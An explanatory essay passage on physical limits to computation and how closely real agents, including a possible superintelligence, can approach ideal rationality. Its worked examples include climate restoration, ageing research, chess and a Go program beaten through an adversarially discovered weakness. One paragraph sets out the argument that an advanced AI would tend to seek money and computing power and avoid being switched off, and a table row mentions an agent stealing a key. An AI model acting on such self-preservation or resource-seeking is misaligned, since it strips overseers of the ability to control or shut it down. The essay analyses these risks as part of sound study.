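| Try every 256-bit key, erasing one bit each time | Energy | Out of reach with the Sun's output, though the agent may be able to steal the key |
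| Forecast the weather on a given day next year | Chaos | Almost certainly impossible, though people can prepare for storms without it |
| Play Go perfectly | Computation | Out of reach by exhaustive search, though programs already beat every human |
| Cure ageing | Time for experiments | Slow to test, but possibly achievable |
| Restore the pre-industrial climate | Energy and moving matter | A large job, but physics allows it |

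The limits are most informative about tasks that specify a method or demand perfection, and much less informative about goals that an agent can reach in many ways.

The climate example shows how little we can learn from a physical minimum about what a superintelligence could do. Roughly one molecule in 2,350 in the air is carbon dioxide. By the formula for pushing a gas particle into part of a box, extracting one molecule takes at least kT ln 2,350, or about 7.8 kT. The air now holds around 1.1 trillion tonnes more carbon dioxide than before industrialization, or 1.5 × 10^40 molecules. Extracting them would take at least 5 × 10^20 joules, about nine months of humanity's present energy use. Real machines need more than ten times the minimum, and the oceans would release more carbon dioxide as the machines worked, but physics doesn't rule out the project. Whether a superintelligence could carry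 it out would depend on its factories and materials and on the consent of governments.

An ageing treatment that is supposed to add ten years to people's lives takes years to test directly, however intelligent the researcher. A superintelligence might shorten the wait by finding early signs in the blood that reliably predict a longer life, but it would have to show that they do. We can't learn from the theory of computation whether such signs exist.

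In the near future, the time needed for experiments and construction will probably hold AI back more than Landauer's limit will. Those delays are much harder to calculate, because they depend on the field and on how much an agent can learn from simulations and existing data.

### What Simon's objection means for machines

Simon's objection to "economic man" applies to every physical agent. With 10^120 operations, a computer could check every combination of at most 398 interacting uncertainties, and no computer can run AIXI. A machine can still make exactly optimal choices in favourable cases, as chess programs do when only a few pieces remain, but it can't do so for every decision it may face.

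Physical limits on computation restrict how close an agent can get to ideal rationality, which is different from restricting what it can achieve. *10 quick takes about AGI* complains that people who call ideal choice "computationally intractable" often don't explain why the first limit would imply the second. In the comments, its author gives the example of engines and computer processors. Counting the possible designs might suggest that nobody could ever find a good one, but engineers do.

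Some theorems about ideal agents apply to real agents without correction. If no agent can earn a higher average reward than AIXI over all computable environments, then no physical agent can either. But theorems that describe how an ideal agent behaves apply to real agents only approximately. For example, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about expected value covers only agents whose preferences are fully consistent. A real agent can't compare all its options consistently, so we can't conclude that it maximizes any single quantity exactly.

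The approximation can still be very good, and Ortega and Braun's formula gives a rough idea of when. With β = 3, the café owner chose the new supplier 83% of the time when it would save her €100. She would choose it 25% of the time if it saved her only €10, close to her default of 20%, and practically every time if it saved her €1,000. The ideal model therefore predicts a limited agent well when much is at stake and the better option is easy to find. It predicts badly when the options are nearly equal, or when finding the better one takes a long search, which the formula does not account for.

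A common argument about AI risk is that a rational agent would tend to seek money and computing power and try to avoid being switched off, because these usually help it achieve almost any goal. Noticing this takes very little computation, so an agent that falls far short of ideal rationality could easily do it. The physical limits therefore give no reason to expect that an advanced AI would fail to notice. They also give no reason to think that a particular AI has such a goal or pursues it consistently, which depends on how its developers trained it.

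We can sometimes predict what a superior agent will achieve without predicting how. The LessWrong post on singularity schools attributes to the novelist Vernor Vinge the view that you can know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move only if you play as well as it does. Yet anyone who knew their ratings could have predicted that the chess engine Komodo would beat Magnus Carlsen in a match. Such predictions need evidence that the agent is better at the task, and they are less reliable in situations unlike those the evidence came from.

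An agent can fall short of the ideal and still be hard to outwit. An agent with incoherent probabilities can lose money whatever happens, but only if an opponent finds the right set of bets. If the inconsistency involves hundreds of connected beliefs, finding it may take the opponent as long as it would have taken the agent, and a weaker opponent would usually do worse.

Humans can sometimes exploit the flaws of a superhuman program. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a Go program that was far stronger than any human professional. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while drawing its moves elsewhere on the board, and the program failed to respond to the danger. Researchers had found this weakness by having another program play a huge number of games against it. They could have inferred from decision theory that the Go program was imperfect, but they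 had to test it to find out where it would fail.
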